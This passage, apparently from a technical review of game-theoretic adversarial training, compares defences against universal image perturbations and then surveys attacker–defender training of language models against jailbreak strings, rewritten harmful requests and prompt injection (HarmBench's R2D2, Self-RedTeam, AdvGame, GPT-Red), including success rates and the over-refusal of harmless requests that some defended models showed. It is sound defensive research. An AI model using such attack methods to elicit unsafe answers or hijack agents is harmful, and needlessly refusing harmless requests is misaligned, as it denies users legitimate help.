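| Training on ten precomputed universal perturbations | 47.6% | 22.3% | 0.0 points |
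| TRADES | 81.6% | 2.2% | −11.0 points |
| Selective feature regeneration | 46.8% | 1.1% | −2.2 points |
| DensePure | 80.2% | 1.0% | −12.1 points |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises the network when its output differs between the clean and the altered image. Selective feature regeneration adds units to the network that repair vulnerable features, and DensePure removes noise from several copies of the image and takes a vote among their predicted labels. Both TRADES and DensePure had a higher universal accuracy than Democratic Training, so the main advantage of Democratic Training is how little it reduces clean accuracy.

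Standard adversarial training reached only 29.5% in this test, compared with 86% in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Shafahi et al. and Benz et al. Here it had only a small set of images and as many attack steps as Democratic Training used. The gap between its result and the 81.6% of TRADES, a closely related method, suggests that results for adversarial training depend heavily on the setup, which makes the failure of the 2018 baseline less surprising.

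A more serious concern is that, as Sun and colleagues describe these experiments, they computed the universal perturbations for the original networks and measured the effect of those same perturbations before and after the repair. An attacker who knows about the repair would compute new ones for the repaired network. Earlier defences have looked much better against old perturbations than against new ones, as Hamm and Mehra's retraining experiments showed. Democratic Training does not train on the test perturbations, so the difference may be smaller, but figures from old perturbations are still best read as an upper limit on robustness.

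### Newer attacks and the missing baseline

Attacks have developed since the 2018 tests. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) optimises the perturbation against a changing model and changing data, whereas earlier attacks kept the network fixed. This corresponds to a game in which the attacker moves first and must anticipate the classifier's response. Such a perturbation would be an interesting test of fictitious play, which aims to prepare the classifier for more than the latest attack.

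In *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add random noise while searching for the universal perturbation. They relate a perturbation's transferability to the stability of the algorithm that produces it, and prove an upper bound on the instability of their own method.

Universal perturbations can also save time in defences that aim for robustness in general. *The Power of Many* (2025) computes a universal transformation once, before training, and then uses it to quickly produce a different perturbation for each image.

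These comparisons mostly omit fictitious play. Benz and colleagues compare their method with universal and standard adversarial training. Xu and Singh describe the 2018 paper as earlier work but do not test its algorithm, and neither do Sun and colleagues. Among these studies, only Mummadi and colleagues compare fictitious play directly with another defence, and they used a version with a different attack and probably far less training. A fairer test would run the published algorithm and universal adversarial training on the same network, at budgets of 8 and 16, and attack both trained networks with several newly computed perturbations.

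## Other algorithms for the same game: reweighting, growing strategy sets and mixtures of classifiers

Fictitious play gives every past move the same weight, even one that stopped being harmful long ago. Other algorithms for zero-sum games keep a different record of the past or weight it differently:

| Algorithm | What it keeps | How it weights it |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating best responses | The opponent's latest move | All weight on that move |
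| Fictitious play | Every past move | Equally |
| Multiplicative weights | The total loss caused by each perturbation on a list | More weight for a higher total |
| Double oracle | Every strategy found so far | By the equilibrium of the game among them |
| Meta adversarial training | A pool of patches that keeps changing | At random, favouring harmful patches |

Wang groups fictitious play with algorithms that access a game only through best responses. A defender who can train a classifier and attack it could therefore switch to double oracle without new tools.

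### Multiplicative weights

Suppose the attacker has a fixed list of m perturbations. Let Sᵢ be the total loss that perturbation ξᵢ would have caused against the classifiers of all rounds so far. In fictitious play, the attacker plays the perturbation with the largest total. With multiplicative weights, it plays a mixture in which ξᵢ has the weight

wᵢ = exp(η·Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(η·Sⱼ)

The step size η controls how strongly the attacker favours the perturbations with the largest totals. A very large η puts nearly all the weight on the perturbation with the largest total, as in fictitious play, while an η close to zero keeps the mixture almost uniform. The classifier best-responds only to the current mixture, because the weights already contain the history.

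In the two-by-two example, f₁ is the better response when the weight of ξ₁ is above 0.6. With η = 1, play goes as follows:

| Round | Weight of ξ₁ | Classifier | Total for ξ₁ afterwards | Total for ξ₂ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | f₂ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.599 | f₂ | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.690 | f₁ | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.550 | f₂ | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.646 | f₁ | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The classifier has now played f₁ in two of the five rounds, which is its equilibrium share. The attacker's average weight on ξ₁ is 0.597, close to its equilibrium value of 0.6. The totals are tied again, so the same five rounds repeat.

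The step usually recommended in theory is much smaller, at η = √(log m / (2T)) for a run of T rounds, or about 0.06 for 100 rounds. The classifier then plays f₂ for the first 18 rounds, and after 100 rounds it has played f₁ 33% of the time, with a worst-case loss of 0.368 instead of 0.34. But if losses lie between 0 and 1, the small step gives a guarantee that fictitious play lacks: the attacker's average loss is within √(2 log m / T) of what the best single perturbation on the list would have achieved, whatever classifiers are played.

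### From approximate training to a worst-case guarantee

Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, used this property to handle training that is only approximately optimal. They assume a training routine that takes any mixture of loss functions and returns a classifier whose loss is at most α times the lowest possible. For perfect training, α = 1. The argument has three steps:

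1. A perfect best response to any mixture of perturbations has a loss of at most v, the value of the game. The trained classifier therefore has a loss of at most αv in every round.
2. The attacker's average loss over all T rounds is then also at most αv.
3. By the regret guarantee, no perturbation on the list can have an average loss against the T classifiers that is more than √(2 log m / T) higher.

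A defender who draws one of the T classifiers at random therefore has a worst-case expected loss of at most

αv + √(2 log m / T)

Chen and colleagues state the bound with the worst-case loss of the best single classifier in place of v. Their proof also supports the bound with v, which is stronger because the best mixture of classifiers has a worst-case loss no higher than that of the best single classifier.

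With 1,000 perturbations, the second term falls to 0.1 after about 1,400 rounds and to 0.01 after about 138,000. A million perturbations would only double these numbers, whereas Robinson's guarantee for fictitious play gets much worse as options are added. Still, 1,400 training runs is a lot for a bound of 0.1, and nobody can measure α for a neural network.

A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers only the perturbations on the list, and those within a pixel budget are far too numerous to list. Chen and colleagues extend the method to continuous sets, with the attacker using projected gradient ascent, but their extension requires the loss to be concave in the attacker's choice, which it isn't for universal perturbations against neural networks. The losses must also be bounded, so cross-entropy has to be clipped, and clipping at 9 makes the second term nine times as large.

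Returning one classifier instead of a distribution over classifiers is NP-hard in general, even with perfect best responses and linear losses. With cross-entropy loss, the defender can avoid this problem by averaging the classifiers' predicted probabilities. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of this average is never higher than the expected loss of a classifier drawn at random from the distribution.

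Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST. They built four sets of corruptions, each with four ways of altering a digit, such as different backgrounds or degrees of shrinking. In each round they trained a small network on the current mixture of corruptions, then raised the weights of the corruptions that had caused high losses. Over ten runs, this clearly outperformed training on an equal mixture, rotating through the corruptions, and training on only one of them. After 50 rounds, the average loss under the worst corruption in each set was:

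| Corruption set | One network drawn at random | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds | 1.31 | 0.34 |
| Shrinking | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| Pixel changes | 1.25 | 0.19 |
| Mixed | 1.25 | 0.33 |

A loss of 1.31 corresponds to a probability of about 27% for the correct digit, and a loss of 0.34 to about 71%. Averaging can help this much only if the networks disagree a lot, so each one must have done poorly on some corruptions that others handled well.

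The comparison with the equal mixture is the most relevant to fictitious play because it isolates the effect of the weights. But the corruptions were fixed in advance, not optimised against the networks.

A defender could use multiplicative weights on the perturbations that Pérolat and colleagues store. The single-network version of their algorithm gives the newest perturbation almost no weight, however harmful it is. Multiplicative weights would raise its share quickly if it kept causing high losses. This would add little computation, because updating the weights only requires measuring the loss under each stored perturbation. This variant appears to be untested.

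### Double oracle

In 2003, McMahan, Gordon and Blum proposed a method that solves a small game exactly and enlarges it when necessary. It starts with a few strategies for each player and repeats three operations:

1. Fill in the table of losses for the strategies found so far, and compute the equilibrium of this small game.
2. Find each player's best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, searching among all strategies and not only those in the table.
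3. Add these responses to the table. If neither improves on the current mixture, stop.

The two searches in the second step are the oracles in the name. If they are exact and neither finds an improvement, the equilibrium of the small game is also an equilibrium of the full one. On the two-by-two example, starting from f₁ and ξ₁, the method needs three rounds:

| Round | Strategies in the table | Equilibrium of the small game | Best responses | Gap |
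|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f₁; ξ₁ | f₁ against ξ₁, loss 0.1 | f₁ and ξ₂ | 0.6 |
| 2 | f₁; ξ₁, ξ₂ | f₁ against ξ₂, loss 0.7 | f₂ and ξ₂ | 0.6 |
| 3 | f₁, f₂; ξ₁, ξ₂ | 40% f₁, 60% ξ₁, loss 0.34 | No improvement | 0 |

Double oracle's main advantage is that it can solve a game without adding every strategy. The example is too small to show this, because the method ends up with the whole table. If a third perturbation caused a loss of 0.3 against both classifiers, it would never be a best response, since ξ₂ does more harm to f₁, ξ₁ does more to f₂, and both do more to the equilibrium mixture. Double oracle would therefore finish without adding it. This could save a lot of work in a game with millions of options and an equilibrium that uses only a few. In the worst case, the method adds every strategy before it stops, and the gap may not shrink from one round to the next.

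Double oracle can also drop bad strategies. In exact fictitious play with 46 classifiers, about 4% of the defender's draws still go to the two classifiers that never trained on a perturbation. The equilibrium of the small game would give those two no weight unless they were useful.

Filling in the table takes relatively little computation. Going from 44 to 45 strategies on each side adds 89 entries, and measuring each on 10,000 images takes 890,000 predictions. This is less work than the two million image gradients that Pérolat and colleagues used for one CIFAR-10 perturbation. As in fictitious play, the weakness is that the attack search can miss harmful perturbations.

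Some adversarial training methods are closely related to this one. They maintain several classifiers and optimise the weights among them, but let the attacker choose any perturbation instead of keeping a table of its past choices.

### A pool of patches that changes during training

In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher give the attacker a large pool instead of a history. In their main experiment the pool holds 1,000 patches, each with its own target label and step size. For each training image, the program:

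1. draws five patches from the pool, with random positions, and selects the one that causes the highest loss;
2. improves that patch with five gradient steps towards its target label;
3. trains the network on the image with the improved patch;
4. moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved one.

The last operation matters because five steps on a single image produce a patch that fits that image too closely. Moving the stored patch only part of the way toward that result averages it over many images. Shafahi and colleagues' universal adversarial training is roughly the special case with one patch, one gradient step and a full move.

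The pool preserves variety among current attacks, so it resembles an approximation of the attacker's present mixed strategy more than a record of past attacks. Fictitious play keeps such a record, but the pool loses old patches because each update overwrites a quarter of the stored patch.

Metzen and colleagues tested the method on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, with patches that cover 14% of the image. The attacks started from random pixels, from a piece of a photograph, or from the most harmful patch found in earlier epochs, and another attack allowed only smooth patterns. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs:

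| Training method | Clean | Random start | Photo start | Smooth | Earlier patches | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Standard adversarial | 57 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 6 |
| Shared adversarial | 58 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 33 | 6 |
| Universal adversarial | 49 | 41 | 9 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Meta adversarial | 59 | 56 | 55 | 53 | 55 | 53 |

Only the pool gave real protection, and it also raised clean accuracy. It kept 57% accuracy under an attack that uses no gradients, compared with 27% for the next best method, so its protection does not seem to come from gradients that are useless to an attacker. Training the pool took about two days on one graphics processor, an hour more than standard adversarial training, while ordinary training took 11 hours.

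The starting patches mattered most. When the pool began with random pixels instead of pieces of photographs, worst-case accuracy fell from 53% to 23%. Taking one gradient step instead of five reduced it to 45%, and drawing one patch instead of five reduced it to 48%.

An experiment on detecting traffic lights tested the effect of pool size more directly. The score was mean average precision, which falls when the detector misses lights or reports lights that are not there. With one gradient step per update, a detector trained against a pool of ten patches scored 0.27 under the worst attack, and one trained against a single patch scored 0.17. The undefended detector scored 0.09 under attack and 0.41 on clean images.

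*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still presents this method as the way to fit adversarial training to universal patches. Metzen and colleagues also tried it against small universal perturbations, with a budget of 20:

| Training method | Clean | Random start | Earlier perturbations | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Standard adversarial | 48 | 33 | 27 | 21 |
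| Universal adversarial | 46 | 23 | 17 | 17 |
| Meta adversarial | 48 | 42 | 39 | 39 |

The baselines were probably weak, which makes the large advantage less convincing. Universal adversarial training used steps of about 2.6, while Shafahi and colleagues used steps as large as the whole budget. Standard adversarial training had five steps of random size per attack. If Metzen and colleagues drew these sizes as they did for patches, half of the attacks could move a pixel by at most 1.8 from its random starting point, in a permitted range 40 wide, so the network would have trained on something close to random noise. Small steps add up in the pool because each patch is reused many times. The patch results are more convincing because shared adversarial training had steps large enough to reach any pixel value and still ended at 6%.

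The attack that starts from earlier perturbations is close to the test for forgetting that Pérolat and colleagues did not run. It reduced the accuracy of a network trained with universal adversarial training to 17%, while a search from random pixels reduced it to 23%. The network may have lost some resistance to old perturbations, or the attack may have been stronger because it built on the searches of many epochs. Either way, the high accuracy that Shafahi and colleagues measured under attacks started from scratch is weaker evidence against forgetting than it seems.

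Metzen and colleagues did not run fictitious play, so it remains unknown how a pool of changing patches compares with a growing store of fixed ones.

### Learning a mixture of classifiers

The methods that return one network all lose the guarantee that comes with a mixture. Meunier and colleagues tried to learn a mixture directly, as a defence against per-input attacks.

To prove that both orders of play have the same value, they let the attacker choose a new distribution of the data instead of a perturbation for each input, with no input moving further than the budget allows. The expected loss is linear in this distribution, and the set of permitted distributions is convex and compact, as a minimax theorem requires.

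Meunier and colleagues prove that an optimal deterministic classifier exists when the classes are far enough apart, so some problems don't need a random one. In a two-dimensional experiment with ten linear classifiers, the best mixture outperformed the best single classifier only when the attacker could move points by more than 2 units.

To find a mixture, they first fix L classifiers and optimise only the probabilities λ₁, …, λ_L. The worst-case loss is a convex function of these probabilities, however complicated the networks are. Each round attacks the current mixture, measures the loss gₖ of each classifier on the attacked inputs, and updates

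λ ← Π(λ − η·g)

where Π projects back to the set of valid probabilities. Classifiers with high losses lose weight. For losses of at most 1 and exact attacks, the best mixture found in T rounds is within 2√(L/T) of the optimum. With four classifiers, a gap of 0.1 takes 1,600 rounds.

Exact attacks are not available, so Meunier and colleagues also propose a version that replaces the maximum over perturbations with a smooth average over random ones. Its error bound contains the factor exp(M/a), where M is the largest possible loss and a is the amount of smoothing. With M = 1, a = 0.1 and four classifiers, keeping this part of the bound below 0.1 would take about 7 × 10¹⁰ random perturbations per image, ignoring constants. The bound may be very loose, but it does not guarantee a small error for images with a practical number of perturbations.

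For CIFAR-10, they train the networks as well as the probabilities. The program picks one network at random, attacks a batch of images against the whole mixture, and takes one training step on that network. From time to time it updates the probabilities. At a budget of 8, the results were:

| Networks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time, relative to one network |
|---|---|---|---|
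| 1 | 81.9% | 45.6% | 1 |
| 2 | 81.9% | 47.0% | about 4 |
| 3 | 81.7% | 46.9% | about 8 |
| 4 | 82.6% | 47.2% | about 12 |

The improvement is 1.6 points, and training takes twelve times as long. Each row shows the better of two runs, and with 10,000 test images, chance can account for differences of about half a point. Meunier and colleagues say the experiments were too expensive to support precise conclusions. The attack used in these tests is another reason for caution.

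### A better attack on randomised classifiers

Pinot and colleagues reported a much larger gain in 2020. They trained one network with standard adversarial training and a second on images perturbed to fool the first, then chose one of the two at random to classify each image. On CIFAR-10, the pair reached 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

The attack was the natural one for a mixture: follow the gradient of the loss averaged over the networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that this attack can miss. Take two linear classifiers and an input at the origin that both classify correctly. The first makes an error when x₁ ≥ 0.9 and the second when x₂ ≥ 0.9, and the attacker may move the input by a distance of at most 1. If each classifier's score changes by one unit per unit of distance, the outcomes are:

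| Input moved to | Average cross-entropy | Classifiers fooled |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.34 | 0 of 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.60 | 0 of 2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.54 | 1 of 2 |

The averaged gradient points along the diagonal. Moving that way raises the average loss most but fools neither classifier, whereas moving straight towards one boundary would fool one of the two. Robey and colleagues found the same conflict between losses and errors for a single classifier. For linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that the averaged attack is equivalent to attacking a different classifier, which may not be in the mixture.

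Their alternative, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each, it computes the step to the nearest decision boundary and adds enough of it to the perturbation to fool that network. It discards the change if the mixture's accuracy rises. For two-class linear classifiers, ARC always finds a harmful perturbation if one exists, although not necessarily the worst one.

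Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the defence of Pinot and colleagues with five architectures on CIFAR-10 and tested it on three other datasets. The table shows accuracy under attack for ResNet-20 and for ResNet-18 on ImageNet:

| | CIFAR-10, budget 8 | ImageNet, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 45.7% | 24.3% |
| Random pair, averaged attack | 61.1% | 35.9% |
| Random pair, ARC | 40.7% | 19.5% |

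The pair was less robust than its first member alone in every comparison. Restarting the averaged attack from ten random points did not help, because the attack already found high losses and high loss was the wrong objective.

They also mixed three networks from DVERGE, a method that trains networks to have different weaknesses. Each network classified about 87% of images correctly under perturbations made for the others, but none under perturbations made for itself. If each perturbation could fool only one network, the mixture would have kept an accuracy of about 58%. The averaged attack reduced its accuracy to 43.4%, and ARC reduced it to 14.9%, so single perturbations must have fooled most of the networks at once on most images. The networks' resistance to each other's perturbations is therefore weak evidence that the mixture will resist perturbations designed for it.

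Meunier and colleagues evaluated their mixtures with gradient attacks adapted to random classifiers. If those attacks averaged losses, as Pinot and colleagues' attacks had, the true accuracy of the mixtures could be lower than the table shows, and the 1.6-point gain could disappear.

### When a random draw helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, then worked out exactly when drawing between two classifiers helps against per-input attacks. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates under attack. Let r be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but cannot fool both with the same perturbation. Randomising helps if and only if

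r > |e₁ − e₂|

In that case the defender should choose each classifier with probability one half, which gives an error rate of (e₁ + e₂ − r)/2. Otherwise the defender should always use the better classifier.

The proof groups the inputs by how the attacker can fool the two classifiers. Suppose the defender uses the first classifier with probability p. An input counted in r is misclassified with probability max(p, 1 − p), because the attacker will fool the more probable classifier. An input on which one perturbation fools both is always misclassified. If only one classifier is vulnerable on an input, the probability is p when it is the first and 1 − p when it is the second. The total error is therefore piecewise linear in p with a single kink at p = 1/2, so its minimum must be at 1/2, 0 or 1.

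The classifiers g₁ and g₂ from Meunier and colleagues illustrate the formula. Both have an error rate of 1 under attack. Half of the inputs are at 0, where an attack can fool either classifier but must move the input in opposite directions to do so, which gives r = 1/2. The mixture's error rate is (1 + 1 − 1/2)/2 = 3/4, as expected.

The theorem also explains why the earlier defence failed. Its second network had an error rate of 1 under attack, so r would have needed to exceed the first network's accuracy under attack. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that its designers found optimal also cannot be a unique optimum.

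For larger mixtures, with the members' error rates sorted so that e₁ ≤ e₂ ≤ …, the mixture's error rate is at least the smallest of e₁, e₂/2, e₃/3 and so on, and at most that of the worst member. A mixture of four networks with error rates of 51% each could therefore reach about 13% at best.

Practice is far from this limit. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed a training method, BARRE, that works much like the classifier's half of double oracle. It starts with one adversarially trained network. It then adds networks one at a time, training each on perturbations made for the whole mixture including itself, and recomputes the best probabilities as it goes. They tested it with ARC on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, using ResNet-18:

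| Defence | Networks run per image | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 1 | 81.0% | 48.7% |
| Random draw from four trained independently | 1 | 81.0% | 51.4% |
| Random draw from four trained with BARRE | 1 | 83.5% | 52.1% |
| Averaged outputs of four, trained with MRBoost | 4 | 85.1% | 52.2% |

The random draw helps here, even under an attack designed to expose its weaknesses. But most of the 3.4-point gain comes from training four networks from different random starting points, and training them against the mixture adds only 0.7 points. The error rate is still 48%. Dbouk and Shanbhag attribute the difficulty to perturbations transferring between networks, which keeps r small.

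Averaging the outputs gives the same robustness and higher clean accuracy, but takes four times as much computation per image. The main benefit of the random draw may therefore be speed. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general way to turn classifiers that add random noise to their input into deterministic ones that perform as well.

### What changes when the perturbation is universal

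All these results on mixtures concern per-input attacks, but some of the theory carries over directly to universal perturbations. The worst-case loss of a mixture is still a convex function of its probabilities, so a defender with a fixed set of networks can optimise the probabilities in the same way. The mixture is also still never worse than its worst member.

The half-and-half rule does not carry over to universal perturbations. If the losses in the two-by-two example are error rates under universal perturbations, the best mixture uses f₁ 40% of the time and has an error rate of 0.34. This is below the per-input limit of 0.35 that follows from the classifiers' worst-case error rates of 0.5 and 0.7. That limit assumes that the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each image. A universal attacker has to choose one perturbation for all images, but it can still pick the one that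 is worst for either classifier, so its success rate is at least 0.7p and at least 0.5(1 − p). This gives a weaker limit of about 0.29.

The condition for randomising to help also differs. Mixing in a second classifier lowers the universal risk exactly when that classifier does better than the first under every perturbation that is worst for the first. In the example, the worst perturbation for f₂ is ξ₁, and f₁ handles ξ₁ well. Real networks may meet this condition, since every universal perturbation in the 2016 experiments changed fewer labels on other networks than on the one it was made for. However, those networks were undefended, and an attacker who knew the mixture would design a perturbation against all of its members, as ARC did with the DVERGE networks.

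Testing this would need a universal counterpart of ARC. The attacker in exact fictitious play maximises the loss averaged over images and past classifiers, so it can miss errors for the same reason as the averaged attack on Pinot and colleagues' pair. A reasonable test would keep the networks from every round on CIFAR-10, optimise their probabilities, and attack the resulting mixture with perturbations designed for single networks, groups of networks and the whole mixture. None of the mixture experiments described here includes a universal attack.

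## Attacker and defender games in language model training

A single string of text, added to many different harmful requests, can make a language model give unsafe answers that it would otherwise refuse. Several groups have trained language models against such attacks in games much like the one between classifier and attacker. The parts correspond roughly as follows:

| Image game | Language model game |
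|---|---|
| Classifier | The language model, or a separate safety filter (the defender) |
| Universal perturbation | One string that the attacker adds to many requests |
| Per-input perturbation | A new version of each request, written by an attacking model |
| Perturbation budget | The new version must keep the meaning of the original request |
| Loss | The verdict of a judge, usually another language model |
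| Clean accuracy | Helpful answers to harmless requests |

Most of the attackers from 2025 and 2026 rewrite each request separately, so these games are closer to the per-input game than to the universal one. Because words can't change by small amounts as pixels can, the attacking models usually learn by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely.

A language model can defeat every attack by refusing every request, an option that an image classifier lacks. Refusing everything would make the model useless, so the payoff must also cover harmless requests. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the defender's reward on a harmful request falls as the attack succeeds, and its reward on a harmless request is a helpfulness score. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) adds training examples that favour the original model's answer to a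 harmless request over a refusal.

### A pool of attack strings

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that compared 18 attack methods on 33 language models, also introduced a defence called R2D2. Its attacker is a pool of 180 strings, each aimed at a particular unsafe answer. For each update of the model, the program:

1. draws eight strings from the pool;
2. improves them in five steps against the current model;
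3. trains the model to make the unsafe answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, along with ordinary conversation examples that preserve its usefulness.

After every 50 updates, the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep it varied.

Keeping the strings saves a lot of computation. Finding one from scratch took 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so finding eight new strings for each of the 500 updates would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours, whereas the entire training run took 128.

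The pool retains far fewer past attacks than fictitious play, which keeps them all and weights them equally. Each string comes up for improvement about once every 22 updates, and the new version overwrites the old one. After 100 updates, only about 1% of the strings would be unchanged, even without the resets. Like the pool of patches that Metzen and colleagues used for images, this one mainly provides a variety of current attacks.

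The string search used in training succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model and 31.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat, a safety-trained model of similar size. The improvement was smaller against other kinds of attack, including those in which a language model rewrites the request. A pool of 180 strings from one search method is therefore less varied than its size suggests. The trained model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, while a comparable model without this training scored 6.5.

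### One model in both roles

An attacking model can change its approach as the defender improves. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, gives the model a harmful or harmless request and asks it to write a disguised version. The same model then answers that version under different instructions.

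A judge model labels whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender is rewarded for giving a harmless answer, for refusing a harmful request, and for answering a harmless request. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. Both roles also get a reward for using the right format, and the attacker gets another for preserving the intent of the request, so only the rewards based on the judge's labels are zero-sum. Both roles always use the current version of the model, so neither trains against past opponents.

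Liu and colleagues tested the method on the open models Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. On disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, the attack success rate fell from 86.4% to 48.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and from 67.5% to 21.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Compliance with harmless requests that look harmful fell only from 99.2% to 97.9% for Qwen and from 98.4% to 93.6% for Llama.

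To find out how much the adapting attacker contributed, they also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on fixed attacks:

| Training of the 14-billion-parameter model | Attack success | Win rate in a conversation test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks, with conversation examples | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with conversation examples | 37.2% | 38.1% |
| Self-play alone | 27.2% | 21.0% |

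Fixed attacks account for almost two thirds of the improvement in the third row, and the adapting attacker adds another 13 points. In the last row, self-play alone gave the safest model, but its answers became much worse, which is why Self-RedTeam mixes in conversation examples.

The adapting defender also made the attacker's tactics more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. Game theory would predict this, since a single move can be a best response to a fixed opponent, but an opponent that learns will eventually block it.

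Newly computed attacks still often succeeded. An automated attacker that spreads its attempt over several conversation turns broke the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in 80% of cases, down from 88% before training.

### Separate models with different rewards

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to training one model as both attacker and defender, and to the zero-sum reward. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender, so their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models.

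AdvGame rejects the zero-sum reward on the grounds that it lets the attacker win too easily. The attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender answers a harmful request helpfully or deflects a harmless one, so gibberish earns no reward. Robey and colleagues argued for a non-zero-sum game with images for a different reason, the gap between loss and errors.

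AdvGame's judge compares two answers and picks the better one, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable than scoring each answer separately. They tested AdvGame and Self-RedTeam with the same judge, using the published Qwen model for Self-RedTeam and training their own Llama version. In the next table, the first three columns of numbers are attack success rates and the last is compliance with harmless requests that look harmful:

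| Model and training | WildJailbreak | Repeated rewriting | String search | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 69.6% | 45.0% | 61.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 37.2% | 23.4% | 98.4% |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 8.5% | 7.2% | 25.3% | 94.4% |
| Llama, original | 58.6% | 42.5% | 42.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 23.7% | 25.3% | 72.8% |
| Llama, AdvGame | 6.4% | 9.1% | 24.4% | 69.9% |

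AdvGame was much more robust than Self-RedTeam to attacks in readable language, which it was designed for. The two methods were about equal against string search, the closest of these attacks to a universal perturbation. AdvGame barely changed scores on a general knowledge test, but the Llama model stopped complying with almost 30% of the harmless requests. Paulus and colleagues call the loss of compliance slight, which fits the Qwen result better than the Llama result. Self-RedTeam's compliance of 72.8% is far below the 93.6% that Liu and colleagues measured for their Llama version, so the results depend a lot on the training run, the judge or both.

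AdvGame has a limited form of memory because it generates training requests and answers using a running average of each model's parameters rather than the newest version. Paulus and colleagues give a decay rate of 0.95. If this is the weight of the old average at each step, a past version loses half its influence in about 14 steps. However, their formula as printed gives 95% of the weight to the newest version, which would leave almost no memory. Either way, the convergence theorem for fictitious play doesn't cover averaged parameters.

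They also removed parts of the method one at a time, again using the Qwen model and WildJailbreak:

| Version of AdvGame | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 8.5% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 16.6% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 30.8% |
| No running average | 49.5% |

Training the attacker to win helped, but it mattered less than the judge or the running average. Another version of AdvGame scored each answer on its own and switched to a learning algorithm much like Self-RedTeam's, but kept separate attacker and defender models and the non-zero-sum reward. Attacks on it succeeded 22.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. Separating the models and changing the reward may explain much of AdvGame's advantage. A non-zero-sum game is plausibly better, but none of these comparisons tests this by changing only the reward.

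### Past opponents

Training two models in turn, each against the other's latest version, can cycle, as it did with image classifiers. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of training. It first teaches a separate attacking model 20 ways of rewriting requests, then alternates between training the defender against a fixed attacker and training the attacker against a fixed defender. The game is zero-sum except for a reward that keeps the attacker's output in the right format.

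*FORK* (2026) provides some evidence of forgetting in a similar procedure. Starting from a guardrail D0, it trained attackers and guardrails in the order A1, D2, A3, D4, A5, D6, A7, D8. It then tested every attacker against every guardrail on the 65 training cases. The attackers' average success rate fell from 51.0% against D0 to 32.7% against D4.

Attacker A3 succeeded in 31.2% of cases against D4, the guardrail that came right after it. A3 was the strongest attacker against D6, so its success rate there must have been at least the 39.1% of A7, which had trained against D6. The guardrail therefore became more vulnerable to an old attacker while adapting to a newer one. The increase is only about five cases, all from the training data, but training on past attacks is meant to prevent this kind of loss.

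OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) used past opponents on a much larger scale. It trained an attacker for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in web pages, emails or files that a model reads during a task. The attacker gains reward when the injected instruction succeeds. The defender gains reward for resisting it and completing the original task, so the two rewards are usually not exact opposites.

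In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, including past OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5. In a smaller self-play experiment, later saved versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every saved version of the defender, so the attacker seems to have forgotten little.

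The researchers then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In held-out scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against this model in fewer than 4% of attempts, but the model had already trained on attacks from the same attacker. A more independent test used attacks written by people. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 had resisted all of them. On other held-out data, the share of attacks it resisted ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

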